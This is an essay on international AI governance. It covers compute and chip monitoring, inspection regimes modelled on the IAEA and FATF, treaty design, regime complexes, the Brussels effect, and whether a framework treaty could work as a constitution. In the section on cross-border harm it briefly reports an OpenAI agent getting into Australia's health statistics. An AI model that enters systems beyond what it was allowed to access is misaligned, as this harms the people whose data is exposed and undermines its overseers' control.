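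**Chip tracking** starts at the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge in *How to Catch a GPU* that monitors could follow every new AI chip to a declared site because there are so few suppliers.

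A server could check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that smugglers had moved to another continent would answer too late. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. It rates chip registries and simple location checks as near-term, meaning that they need engineering but no basic research. Meters on the chip that count its operations might take up to four years to develop and another four to become widespread.

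Chips already in use are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the rest, but that roughly a million might remain unaccounted for.

### Counting software and counting uranium

Many people who want an international inspectorate for AI point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Jonas Gahr Støre compared the institution proposed by Finland and Norway to it, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). A common objection is that the IAEA counts something physical. It treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or eight kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for a bomb. AI capabilities have no equivalent, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential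 Opacity* (2026) warns that an "IAEA for AI" might therefore copy the agency's form without what makes it work. A thief can also copy a model without anything going missing.

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge accepts that a finished model is intangible, but says in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that training one takes expensive equipment and enormous amounts of electricity, which inspectors can find.

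Evidence suggests that satellite images can reveal large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that searches these images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. The largest sites need conspicuous cooling plants, whereas a site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. This is a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But a state that deliberately hid a site might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

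Belfield's answer is therefore stronger when the treaty's limit is higher. At half their top speed, 1,000 hidden H100s would need about 23 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, but more than six years to perform 10²⁶. Inspectors could be fairly confident of compliance with a rule for the largest training runs, but much less confident of compliance with a halt at 10²⁴ FLOP. They could hardly enforce a rule on every cluster of 16 chips without on-site inspections. Counting chips also helps less once someone has stolen a trained model, because running a copy takes far fewer chips than training it did.

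### Inspectors or peer reviewers

Under the IAEA's safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material, and the agency checks the declaration with seals, cameras and routine visits. It can also ask for a special inspection when it considers its information insufficient, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes. If a state doesn't comply, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council. The board reported Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions later that year.

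The IAEA's inspection system works well for declared nuclear material and less well for secret activity. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on governing solar geoengineering, observes that the troubling cases have typically involved states keeping inspectors out of suspect facilities. The discovery of Iraq's covert programme in 1991 depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, according to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026). The IAEA later wrote an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but states can decline to join it.

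Iran also shows how quickly inspectors can lose track of declared material. It declared a new enrichment facility at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, but military attacks on its nuclear sites prevented the IAEA from visiting the next day as planned. In November 2026 the agency still didn't know the facility's exact location, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Its last figure for Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, was 17 months old. Nobody outside Iran can show that none of this uranium has been diverted, though the lack of access doesn't prove that any has.

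The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, checks compliance without a treaty or inspectors of its own. Experts from other governments review a country's laws against the Task Force's standards, then visit to see whether the authorities apply those laws. A country that doesn't fix serious weaknesses in time can be put on a public "grey list", and the worst cases go on a "black list". The Task Force can't fine anyone, but banks elsewhere become warier of doing business with a listed country. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing cuts the money flowing into a country by 7.6 percent of GDP on average.

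| | IAEA safeguards | Financial Action Task Force |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A binding agreement with each state | Political commitments by more than 200 jurisdictions |
| What it examines | Nuclear material and the sites that hold it | Laws, and how well authorities apply them |
| Access | Inspectors enter declared sites; wider access needs a further agreement | Reviewers visit by arrangement and interview officials and companies |
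| Sanctions | Report to the Security Council, where five states have a veto | Public listing, and calls for members to take extra precautions |
| Main weakness | Secret sites | Little direct evidence about any one company |

A treaty on testing and incident reports could begin with the Task Force's method. Reviewers would ask whether a country requires outside tests, whether its regulator has enough staff, and whether it has ever acted on a bad result. They could do this without seeing a model's weights, so governments would have less reason to fear espionage. A treaty that limits training needs something closer to the IAEA, because one secret training run could matter more than the quality of a country's laws.

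Peer review would probably have less effect on the most powerful countries. In 2016 reviewers gave the United States the lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but the Financial Action Task Force didn't put it on its list. Listing a country also works only if others then treat it differently. Banks can't easily do without foreign banks, but an AI developer in a listed country might lose nothing unless foreign regulators demanded extra tests or customers went elsewhere.

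### Two cases for an agency

Belfield's paper, written in 2024 and released in July 2025, proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help more countries share in AI's benefits. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes. At first it would only compare what companies had published with what they had promised. It would later add remote checks on chips, and finally visits to data centres. Belfield notes that the IAEA agreed its model for inspections only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding in 1957.

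Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that didn't comply with the agency's safeguards. This resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule that members may supply certain nuclear goods only under IAEA safeguards. A state couldn't rely on a stockpile for long, because new generations of chips soon outperform old ones. The agreement would need active support only from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield thinks a chip registry could start with reports from just six companies.

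Belfield acknowledges that the plan would encourage smuggling and could spur other countries to build their own chip industries. States without good access might also resent it, as they resent the nuclear treaty's division between states that are allowed weapons and states that are not. He expects the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China.

His sanction would be most effective against countries that import many chips but have little regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both of which he mentions. It would be least effective against the United States and China, where the frontier developers are. American companies design most of the chips, so the other members could hardly use an embargo against the United States. China has less to lose because American export controls already restrict its purchases, although the agreement would offer it a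 way to regain access.

Chesterman and Hall (2026), who were both involved in the UN's earlier advisory body on AI, want to start without either power. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, published during the UN's Geneva meetings in July, they propose an agency that would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reports, help governments build regulators, and give them a trusted place to share information about risks. It would not license every model. They suggest that a coalition including Britain, France, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states could begin without a universal treaty, because waiting for unanimity "would mean paralysis".

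This agency would be easier to create, and smaller countries could use its work immediately. But it would have no right to enter a laboratory in California or Beijing, and Chesterman and Hall propose no penalty for a developer that ignored it. They argue that the United States and China will be indispensable "in the long run" but shouldn't delay the start. That seems right for setting common standards and training regulators. To audit developers, the coalition would need something they want, which in practice means access to its members' markets.

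### Waiting for the powerful or starting without them

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, cannot take effect until 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it, so a single holdout can block it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but never ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. More than 170 countries have ratified the treaty, but it is still not in force thirty years later.

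The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not taken effect, but its preparatory organisation already runs a worldwide network of sensors, which detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The organisation can't send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect. Governments could likewise build a chip registry and train inspectors before an AI treaty was in force, though until then the inspectors would need permission for each visit.

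The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, needed ratification by any 50 states to take effect, which it did in January 2021. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty doesn't oblige anyone to dismantle a warhead, and its members have mostly promised to remain without nuclear weapons. Supporters hope it will gradually make nuclear weapons less acceptable.

If an AI treaty required both the United States and China to ratify it before it took effect, either could block it. If it required no particular country to ratify, its members might all be countries without a frontier developer. Such a treaty could still be useful because its members would buy AI models, whereas members of the weapons ban don't buy warheads. They could require tests of every model sold in their territory, wherever its developer was based, but they couldn't limit training in countries outside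 the treaty. Negotiators could therefore let the testing duties begin after perhaps 30 ratifications and delay any limit on training until both the United States and China had joined.

### Making it costly to stay out

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with holdouts. Article 4 required parties to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the protocol in 1990 and to stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Parties later stopped importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries. A country outside the protocol could keep trading if the parties found that it met the same limits and reported its data. The restrictions therefore punished non-compliance more than non-membership, which made them easier to defend as environmental policy rather than protectionism.

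Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Its limits on trade with non-members probably helped, but so did the fund for poorer countries and the new substitutes for CFCs, which makes it hard to say how much the limits contributed.

The parties also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them, but decided this wasn't feasible. AI would pose the same problem on a larger scale. Trager and colleagues' plan to ban imports that use AI from uncertified countries might work for a robot with a foreign model inside it, but not for a car designed using an untested model, because a customs officer couldn't tell that the model had been used.

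A simpler option is Emmanuel Macron's proposal, reported by dpa-AFX, to make market access depend on the Paris Call's principles. France can't easily do this alone, because the AI Act sets the conditions for selling general-purpose models across the EU. No official EU representative took part in the Paris talks, according to the newspaper Al Bayan. The EU could, however, add independent testing to the act's existing duties. An excluded developer's government might challenge the condition under trade law. Europe's defence would be stronger if many countries applied the same test to their own companies.

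A developer has a financial reason to comply when it would lose more revenue by refusing than it would spend on compliance. Suppose it earns 100 a year and complying with the treaty costs 10, so it keeps 90 if it complies. If 60 of its revenue comes from treaty states that exclude developers who don't comply, refusing leaves it with 40, which is 50 less. If only 5 comes from those states, refusing leaves it with 95, which is 5 more. The break-even point is 10, where it keeps 90 either way.

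Exclusion also has to keep the developer's services out of treaty states. If customers there could still get half of those services, for example through foreign resellers, the break-even point would rise to 20. A company that gives away its model's weights may have almost no sales to lose, and people can keep copying the files after a regulator bans them.

The developer's own government could also change the result. The last column below shows the case where that government opposes the treaty and cancels contracts worth 25 if the developer complies.

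| Revenue from treaty states | Developer complies | Developer stays out | Developer complies, but loses contracts at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | 40 | 65 |
| 30 | 90 | 70 | 65 |
| 5 | 90 | 95 | 65 |

When treaty states provide 30, the developer would normally comply, but pressure from its government makes staying out slightly more profitable. A large group of treaty states could resist such pressure better than a small one.

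Excluding a leading model would also hurt the treaty states, because their hospitals, banks and security agencies might need it. In June 2026 Donald Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, and G7 leaders then discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Macron said nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. The risk of losing customers gives Washington a reason to keep supplying them, but until the treaty states have good alternatives, excluding American models may hurt them before it hurts the developers.

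## One foundation or many overlapping regimes

People who want a single treaty usually argue that the world needs one common instrument because AI's risks cross borders, separate national rules leave gaps and raise costs, and companies and governments exploit the differences. In *Regulating AI Across Borders*, Ullah and Sohail (2025) use this argument to support a binding treaty on all kinds of AI. Each premise is at least partly true, but the premises support different kinds of instrument.

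### Testing the argument

Frontier AI creates risks that cross borders. In one case, an OpenAI agent got into Australia's health statistics. Other harms are more local. Ullah and Sohail mention wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, which a country can prevent by regulating its own police. Even a danger that crosses borders doesn't require the same rule everywhere. If the United States made its developers secure their models properly, people in Kenya would be safer even if Kenya passed no law. But American officials have little reason to protect people in Kenya, so Kenya would want a treaty that obliges the United States to require this security. This is a good argument for binding the few countries that host frontier developers, but a weaker one for binding other countries.

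Separate rules leave gaps. For example, no law clearly requires outside tests of every new frontier model. But this gap exists because governments haven't chosen to fill it, and they could leave it open in a treaty too, as they did in the Council of Europe's convention.

The drawbacks are easier to measure. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of them in the EU and 7 percent in Britain, relative to the United States. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation, mainly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, although the Commission couldn't yet enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models.

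Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet regulation delayed more models in the EU than in Britain. GovAI thinks the likely reasons are the EU's tougher enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. Countries that adopted the same treaty text could therefore still treat developers quite differently.

Ullah and Sohail also argue that companies can move to places with weaker safeguards, but they offer little data on how often this happens. Moving a head office wouldn't free a company that sells in Europe from the AI Act. A developer might gain more by moving work that never reaches a market. If one country regulated models used only inside a company and another didn't, the developer could build its riskiest prototypes in the second. A treaty would stop this only if that country joined.

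A common instrument doesn't have to be a treaty. A shared reference is enough for definitions and reporting forms, but it can't give Australia a right to be told about an intrusion or make a foreign company pay for damage. The argument from costs therefore mostly supports shared standards, and the argument from cross-border harm supports a few binding duties, but neither shows that one treaty should contain all the rules.

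### Regime complexes and forum shopping

In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, Raustiala and Victor (2004) named the alternative to a single foundation a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no agreed hierarchy among them. Their example is the ownership of plant genes, seeds and extracts.

For most of history anyone could use these resources freely. In 1983 developing countries used the UN's food and agriculture agency, which they dominated, to declare the resources the common heritage of mankind. The United States wanted private companies to own improved plants, so it pursued the issue in the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), where it could offer access to its market in return. Developing countries then put their own demands, including a share of the profits, into the biodiversity convention of 1992.

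Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to give the answer one wants. The WTO and the biodiversity convention had broadly the same members, but trade ministers dominated the WTO and environment ministers dominated the convention, and the resulting rules clashed. Governments sometimes create such a clash deliberately to force a new negotiation, a tactic Raustiala and Victor call strategic inconsistency.

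Forum shopping already happens in AI governance. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, but the United States vetoed it in the G7, and the talks moved to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The United States now promotes Pax Silica, and China promotes its own organisation in Shanghai. A single treaty wouldn't end forum shopping, because no treaty automatically ranks above the others and a dissatisfied state can always start a rival. It can also be useful, as supporters of the Ottawa landmine treaty found.

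Governments eventually resolved the conflict over plants. International gene banks had given samples to anyone who asked, but the biodiversity convention let states control access to their plants. The banks tried ignoring the new rule or separating samples collected before 1992 from later ones, but separation was unworkable because a modern crop variety may descend from dozens of strains. In 2002 governments agreed on a treaty that created a common pool for 64 food and feed crops. Raustiala and Victor think this sequence is typical. In their view, governments write vague rules, try to work around the conflicts, and negotiate again only when the workarounds fail.

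This gives some support to the case for overlapping regimes, but the repair took ten years and required a treaty, though a narrow one that addressed the specific conflict between two sets of rules.

### The case for leaving the regimes separate

Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, argue that separate regimes can work better than any single treaty that governments would realistically accept. They expect a comprehensive regime only where nearly all the most powerful states want much the same thing. Otherwise a single treaty will probably be weak, so it is unfair to judge today's untidy arrangements against an ideal one.

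In their account, separate regimes are more flexible than a single one because states can join the agreements that suit them and refuse the rest. Separate regimes are also more adaptable because governments can try several approaches at once and keep the ones that work.

A single regime, by contrast, can become a monopoly that nobody manages to fix. The Kyoto Protocol had one official system for crediting projects that cut emissions in developing countries. According to studies that Keohane and Victor cite, perhaps two-thirds or more of the credits didn't represent real cuts, but the system was very hard to reform. Kazakhstan tried for over a decade to join the group of countries that could trade emissions under the protocol, and the procedures kept it out even though its joining would have helped.

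The climate comparison has limits. If one country designs a bad carbon market, the others can still cut their own emissions, but a single badly secured AI laboratory might cause a disaster however careful the rest were. Experiments with weak rules are therefore more dangerous for AI. Keohane and Victor could answer that a comprehensive treaty wouldn't help either if the laboratory's government stayed outside it.

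They also accept that separate regimes can produce gridlock or a race to the bottom, and they propose six tests for whether a regime complex is working: coherence, accountability, effectiveness, determinacy (rules clear enough to plan by), sustainability, and epistemic quality, which includes whether the rules fit the science and can change with it. The AI rules do fairly well on coherence, since they rarely contradict each other. They do badly on accountability, because a country harmed by a foreign model has almost no one to hold responsible. Fixed compute thresholds lower their epistemic quality. In lecture slides from the same year, *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane (2010) conceded that an optimal comprehensive regime would be better and recommended making the best of a bad situation.

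### Whether to centralise AI governance

Cihon, Maas and Kemp applied this debate to AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They define centralisation as the degree to which one global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. They weigh six considerations, drawing mostly on the history of trade and environmental agreements.

| Consideration | Favours one central body? | Example |
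|---|---|---|
| Political power | Yes | Environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with the WTO |
| Efficiency and participation | Yes | Many separate meetings strain poorer states and civil society groups |
| Slowness and brittleness | No | In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in 8 months; 125 parties took 91 months in the round that began in 1986 |
| Breadth against depth | No | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
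| Forum shopping | Depends | Moving to a new forum can break a deadlock or produce a weaker agreement |
| Policy coordination | Depends | The WTO made trade rules coherent, but separate bodies sometimes coordinate by themselves |

The ozone rules show that a poorly coordinated treaty can solve one environmental problem while adding to another. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying gases with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Its parties did not agree to limit these substitutes until 2016.

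The argument about participation looks stronger for AI now than it did in 2020. A small government that wanted a say in 2026 had to follow meetings in Geneva, Paris and Bridgetown, among others. But the trade-off between broad membership and strict rules has also become harder, because a central body strict enough to be useful would probably not include the United States.

Cihon and colleagues worry most about creating a badly designed central body that is hard to replace, which they call "a fate worse than fragmentation". A weak treaty can block a stronger one. Governments that dislike strict rules can say the subject is already covered, the existing body takes up diplomats' time and money, and its public failure can discredit the next proposal. Keohane and Victor saw something similar in the climate talks, where developing countries and China attacked efforts to work in smaller groups even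 though the formal talks were making little progress. A government may even choose a weak forum on purpose, to satisfy voters who want action.

The Council of Europe's convention is a partial counterexample, because it is weak and yet leaders launched three new appeals after it opened for signature. It is only partial because the convention was never the obvious place for rules on frontier models, and a UN treaty open to every country would be much easier to present as final.

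In 2020 Cihon and colleagues recommended watching the separate bodies before deciding, to see whether their rules conflict, whether they coordinate, and whether they fill gaps on their own. Nearly seven years later, binding rules seldom conflict and there is some coordination on testing, but gaps remain in independent testing and cross-border incident reports. That record justifies adding a common element to the existing rules, but not replacing them.

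### The Brussels effect

A common reference can also arise without negotiation. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies apply EU rules outside Europe. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) explains her argument that companies do this mainly because the EU market is too big to ignore and running separate systems is too expensive, rather than because they admire European values.

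The AI Act's duty to evaluate a model could spread this way quite easily, because a developer that tests a model for Europe has also tested the model it sells in Kenya. A change to the finished product is easier to confine to Europe.

The evidence for a Brussels effect in frontier AI is thin. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies, which found that nearly half of those that mention the AI Act in their disclosures have headquarters outside the EU. Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) says these non-EU companies have no legal obligation to follow the act, but a foreign headquarters doesn't prove that, because the act also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. Mentioning the act also doesn't show that a company complies with it, and few of these companies can be frontier developers.

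Companies often find ways to comply only in Europe. The Brussels Times, though optimistic about the AI Act, acknowledges that some American firms responded to earlier EU laws by redesigning only their European services. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) found a similar split in web tracking. Of 525 widely used websites, 28 percent showed cookie banners in every country studied, while many others showed them mainly in the EU. The paper calls this a "Brussels shield" because it protects Europeans and few others. Websites can easily detect where a visitor is, so the comparison with safety testing isn't exact. But AI developers can also treat Europe separately by delaying or withholding models, as Meta did with about 26 percent of its releases there.

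Even within the EU, some developers seem not to have published the summaries of their training data that the act requires. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, wrote *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* when the Commission's powers took effect in August 2026. The group found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax.

Policy ideas may still spread without credit. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for third-party evaluators in September, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had already made much of his programme law and that he didn't mention this. The summer's break-ins probably influenced him more than European law did, and the AI Act doesn't require outside evaluators.

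Industry seems to have influenced US state laws more than the EU has. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice passed. Gillani (2025), in *On the Eighth Day of Data… AI Regulation*, likewise saw the world leaning towards the looser British and American approach instead of copying Europe.

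Even a strong Brussels effect would be an unreliable foundation, because the EU could weaken the AI Act by itself and people elsewhere would lose whatever protection they had gained from it. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) also criticizes the effect as compliance without legitimacy. Kenyans, for example, can't vote in the European elections that help determine these rules.

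### Technical standards

Regulators could instead adopt the same technical standards, which countries would not have to ratify. A standard describes how to do something, such as test a model's hacking skills, and a law can require or reward its use.

Organisations already share some general AI standards. ISO/IEC 42001, from two international standards bodies, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, and the American agency NIST publishes a voluntary framework for AI risks. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) matches both to the EU's AI Act so that companies can reuse their evidence, but warns that an ISO certificate doesn't show compliance with the act. Only the EU's own harmonised standards will create a presumption of compliance, once the EU adopts them. The paper also notes that the act, the ISO standard and NIST's guidance only partly cover general-purpose models and agents.

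Frontier AI does not yet have a test that several regulators formally accept. The common evaluation framework promised in the Paris Call could become one, and California could use the yearly review of its definitions to bring international work into state law, but neither has happened yet.

Even with a good standard, governments would still have to decide who must run a test and how much danger is too much. Ullah and Sohail also worry that large companies shape the rules inside standards bodies. This is hard to avoid because those companies employ many of the experts, but governments can at least decide which standards to accept.

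### A thin treaty that connects the regimes

Governments could also agree on a short common instrument that connects existing rules and leaves most of them in place. The Belfer Center's *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, a summary of Keohane and Victor's paper, gives the UN climate convention a similar "umbrella role". The convention would provide a legal framework, information and a place to negotiate, while governments would do much of the work through other agreements. Cihon and colleagues also see promise in a modular framework that lets smaller groups of states go ahead. This design would fit Guterres's refusal to assume a single model for every country.

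Such an instrument could easily become a catalogue of existing laws. To do more, it would first need common terms and units, including one method for counting training compute. Countries could keep different thresholds, but a developer would no longer have to work out whether two laws measured the same thing.

It would also need a duty to pass on incident reports. If an American company's agent entered an Australian database, the company would report to its own government, which would have to tell Australia within a fixed time, perhaps 72 hours.

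Someone would have to settle conflicts between regimes, even if such conflicts are rare now. When governments negotiated a protocol on trade in genetically modified organisms, they put enormous effort into a savings clause to protect WTO rules. Raustiala and Victor report that lawyers still debated whether such clauses work. Naming a committee of regulators to settle conflicts would be more useful than adding another vague clause.

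Countries would need a predictable way to connect their own rules to the common instrument. A regulator that met published criteria should qualify automatically, so others could rely on its tests through mutual recognition. If every member had to agree, a willing country could wait as long as Kazakhstan did.

Finally, the instrument should be hard to use to block further regulation. It could state that any group of members may adopt stricter rules, and expire after a set period unless its members renewed it. Before each renewal, a review would list the dangers that no regime covered, and the members would have to vote on whether to open negotiations about them.

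Governments could put the common terms and test criteria in a voluntary text, but the duty to notify other countries has to be binding, so even this minimal design needs a short treaty. Australia would benefit from the treaty only if the United States joined.

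## Whether a framework treaty could work as a constitution

A short treaty with common terms and a duty to pass on incident reports would bind its members, but few people would call it a constitution. A constitution sets up institutions that govern people and limits what those institutions can do. Giegerich's *The Is and the Ought of International Constitutionalism* describes a growing number of scholars who discuss, and often advocate, turning international law or parts of it into a world constitution. Their main examples include the UN Charter, and diplomats have also called the 1982 convention on the law of the sea a constitution. Both treaties help show what an AI treaty would need to rank above other law.

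### What makes an instrument constitutional

Nico Krisch's *The case for pluralism in postnational law* distinguishes two constitutional traditions. In one, which was strong in England and nineteenth-century Germany, a constitution limits a power that already exists. In the other, that of the American and French revolutions, it is the foundation of all public power. Under an AI constitution of the revolutionary kind, Washington, Beijing and Brussels would hold their powers over AI only because the treaty granted them. None of the proposals for an AI treaty would make national and regional powers depend on the treaty in this way.

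Dunoff and Trachtman (2008), in *A Functional Approach to Global Constitutionalism*, complain that scholars define the subject loosely and often advocate rather than analyze. They ask instead what constitutional rules do. Some rules enable a body to make law, some constrain it, and others make up for protection that people lose when decisions move from national to international bodies. For example, a developer can usually challenge its national regulator in court. If an international agency could stop a training run, the developer might have nowhere to appeal unless the treaty also created a tribunal.

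This approach suggests a checklist. A treaty is more constitutional the more of these things it does:

- creates institutions;
- divides powers among them, and between them and the member states;
- ranks above other rules that conflict with it;
- limits what its own institutions may do;
- lets someone review whether they have kept to those limits;
- is harder to change than ordinary rules.

A tennis club's statutes could have half the features on this list, since they create a committee, divide up its work and may require a two-thirds vote to change. Rank, limits and review are therefore better signs that a treaty works as a constitution. Binding force isn't on the list because every treaty has it.

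### The UN Charter

The UN Charter of 1945 created the General Assembly, the Security Council and the International Court of Justice, and it divides work among them. For instance, the Assembly may not normally make recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it.

The Charter also ranks above other treaties. Under Article 103, if members' duties under the Charter conflict with their duties under any other international agreement, "their obligations under the present Charter shall prevail". Those duties include carrying out the Security Council's decisions. In 1992 the Council ordered Libya to comply with demands to hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie. Libya wanted to try them itself, relying on a 1971 treaty on aviation crimes. The International Court of Justice declined to protect Libya's position while the case continued, because the duty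 under the Charter appeared to prevail.

An AI treaty would be in the same position as the aviation treaty. If its members had promised to sell each other chips and the Security Council banned sales to one of them, the others would have to obey the ban, and no clause in the AI treaty could change that.

An amendment to the UN Charter needs the support of two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Unlike most treaty amendments, it then binds even the members that voted against it.

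Fassbender (1998), in *The United Nations Charter as Constitution of the International Community*, accepts that the Charter began as a treaty but argues that fifty years of practice have made it the constitution of the whole international community, including those who never joined it. Others defend the general idea more cautiously. Kleinlein (2012), for instance, in *Between Myths and Norms*, first distinguishes the different developments that lawyers have grouped together under this idea.

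Fassbender's claim is weakest on the limits to the Security Council's power and the review of its decisions. The Charter requires the Council to act in line with the UN's purposes and principles, but no court has a general power to annul a decision that doesn't. The lack of such a court doesn't defeat the claim by itself, because Britain has a constitution even though its courts can't strike down an act of Parliament. But British voters can remove their government, and no one can vote out the Security Council. Article 103 of the Charter also covers only conflicts with other international agreements, so it doesn't settle what a national judge should do when a Council decision conflicts with the national constitution.

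Krisch objects to the political effect of calling the Charter a constitution. He recognises that the label could help people criticise the veto, as Fassbender hopes, but thinks it would do more to make an unequal arrangement look legitimate.

### "A constitution for the oceans"

Tommy Koh, a Singaporean diplomat, chaired the last years of the talks on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and called the result "a constitution for the oceans". Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, repeated the comparison at the convention's thirtieth anniversary, saying the convention was a firm foundation and a permanent document that provided order and predictability (United Nations, 2012). Koh (2022), in *UNCLOS is 40 today. Should we celebrate?*, also praises it for replacing chaos with order, after decades in which countries had claimed parts of the sea unilaterally, starting with the United States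 in 1945.

The convention meets much of the checklist. It created a tribunal in Hamburg and an authority in Jamaica that controls deep-seabed mining. Among its members, it prevails over four older treaties on the sea. Members may make other agreements with each other only if these are compatible with the convention's purpose. A chamber of the tribunal can hear complaints that the seabed authority has exceeded its powers, including some from companies with mining contracts, but the chamber can't annul the authority's rules.

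Members also accept compulsory dispute settlement. By joining, a state agrees that another member can take most disputes to judges or arbitrators without asking for its consent again. States can opt out for a few subjects, such as sea boundaries and military activities. The Philippines used this procedure against China over the South China Sea and won on most points in 2016. China refused to take part and rejected the ruling. According to Marina Civil's interview *Tommy Koh on undersea sabotage*, China still questions the compulsory procedures.

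Some 170 countries have ratified the convention, but the United States never has. According to the interview, it nevertheless adheres to the convention's principles, which is true of most of them but not of those on seabed mining. In April 2025 Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for companies to mine the international seabed under American law, without the seabed authority's approval. A country that stays outside a treaty can choose which of its rules to follow. If the United States treated an AI treaty the same way, it might well use the treaty's testing methods and ignore a limit on training.

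The convention is also very hard to change. Koh thinks renegotiating it today would be highly unrealistic, even though it deals poorly with rising sea levels and sabotage of undersea cables. States have added separate agreements instead, most recently the High Seas Treaty of 2023. A 1994 agreement rewrote the seabed mining rules partly to satisfy the United States, which still did not join.

### The Kadi case

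The UN Charter ranks above other treaties, but the European Court of Justice, relying on European law, still refused to give effect to a Security Council decision (*Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)*, 2008).

In October 1999 the Security Council ordered all states to freeze the Taliban's funds, because the Taliban were sheltering Osama bin Laden. It set up a Sanctions Committee of all its members to run the system. In December 2000 it extended the freeze to bin Laden's associates and told the committee to keep a list of them, based on information from governments and regional organisations. On 17 October 2001 the committee added Yassin Abdullah Kadi, who lived in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. Two days later the European Commission added him to its own list, under the EU regulation that applied the freeze in Europe. Al Barakaat, a Swedish foundation, was listed in November. The EU never told either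 of them what the evidence was.

Kadi asked the EU's lower court to annul the regulation as it applied to him, arguing that it violated his rights to property, to a hearing and to effective review by a court. He lost in 2005. According to the press release *The Court annuls the Council regulation freezing Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat's funds* (2008), the lower court held that EU members had to obey the Security Council and that the UN Charter prevailed over European law. It could therefore check the regulation only against *jus cogens*, the few rules of international law, such as the ban on torture, that no state may set aside.

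The Court of Justice overturned that ruling on 3 September 2008. It called the EU's founding treaty a "basic constitutional charter" and held that no international agreement could prejudice the treaty's constitutional principles, which include respect for fundamental rights. The judges said they were reviewing the EU's regulation, not the Security Council's resolution, so annulling the regulation would not affect the resolution's priority in international law. They also noted that the UN Charter lets each member choose how to carry out such resolutions in its own legal system. Even if the UN Charter had a rank within EU law, fundamental rights would rank above it.

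As a fallback, the European Commission argued that the European Court of Justice should not intervene so long as the UN gave listed people an acceptable chance to be heard. The court found that the UN committee's procedure was "in essence diplomatic and intergovernmental". The committee decided by consensus, so any member could block a person's removal from the list. Listed people could not argue their case or send a lawyer, and the committee did not have to give its reasons.

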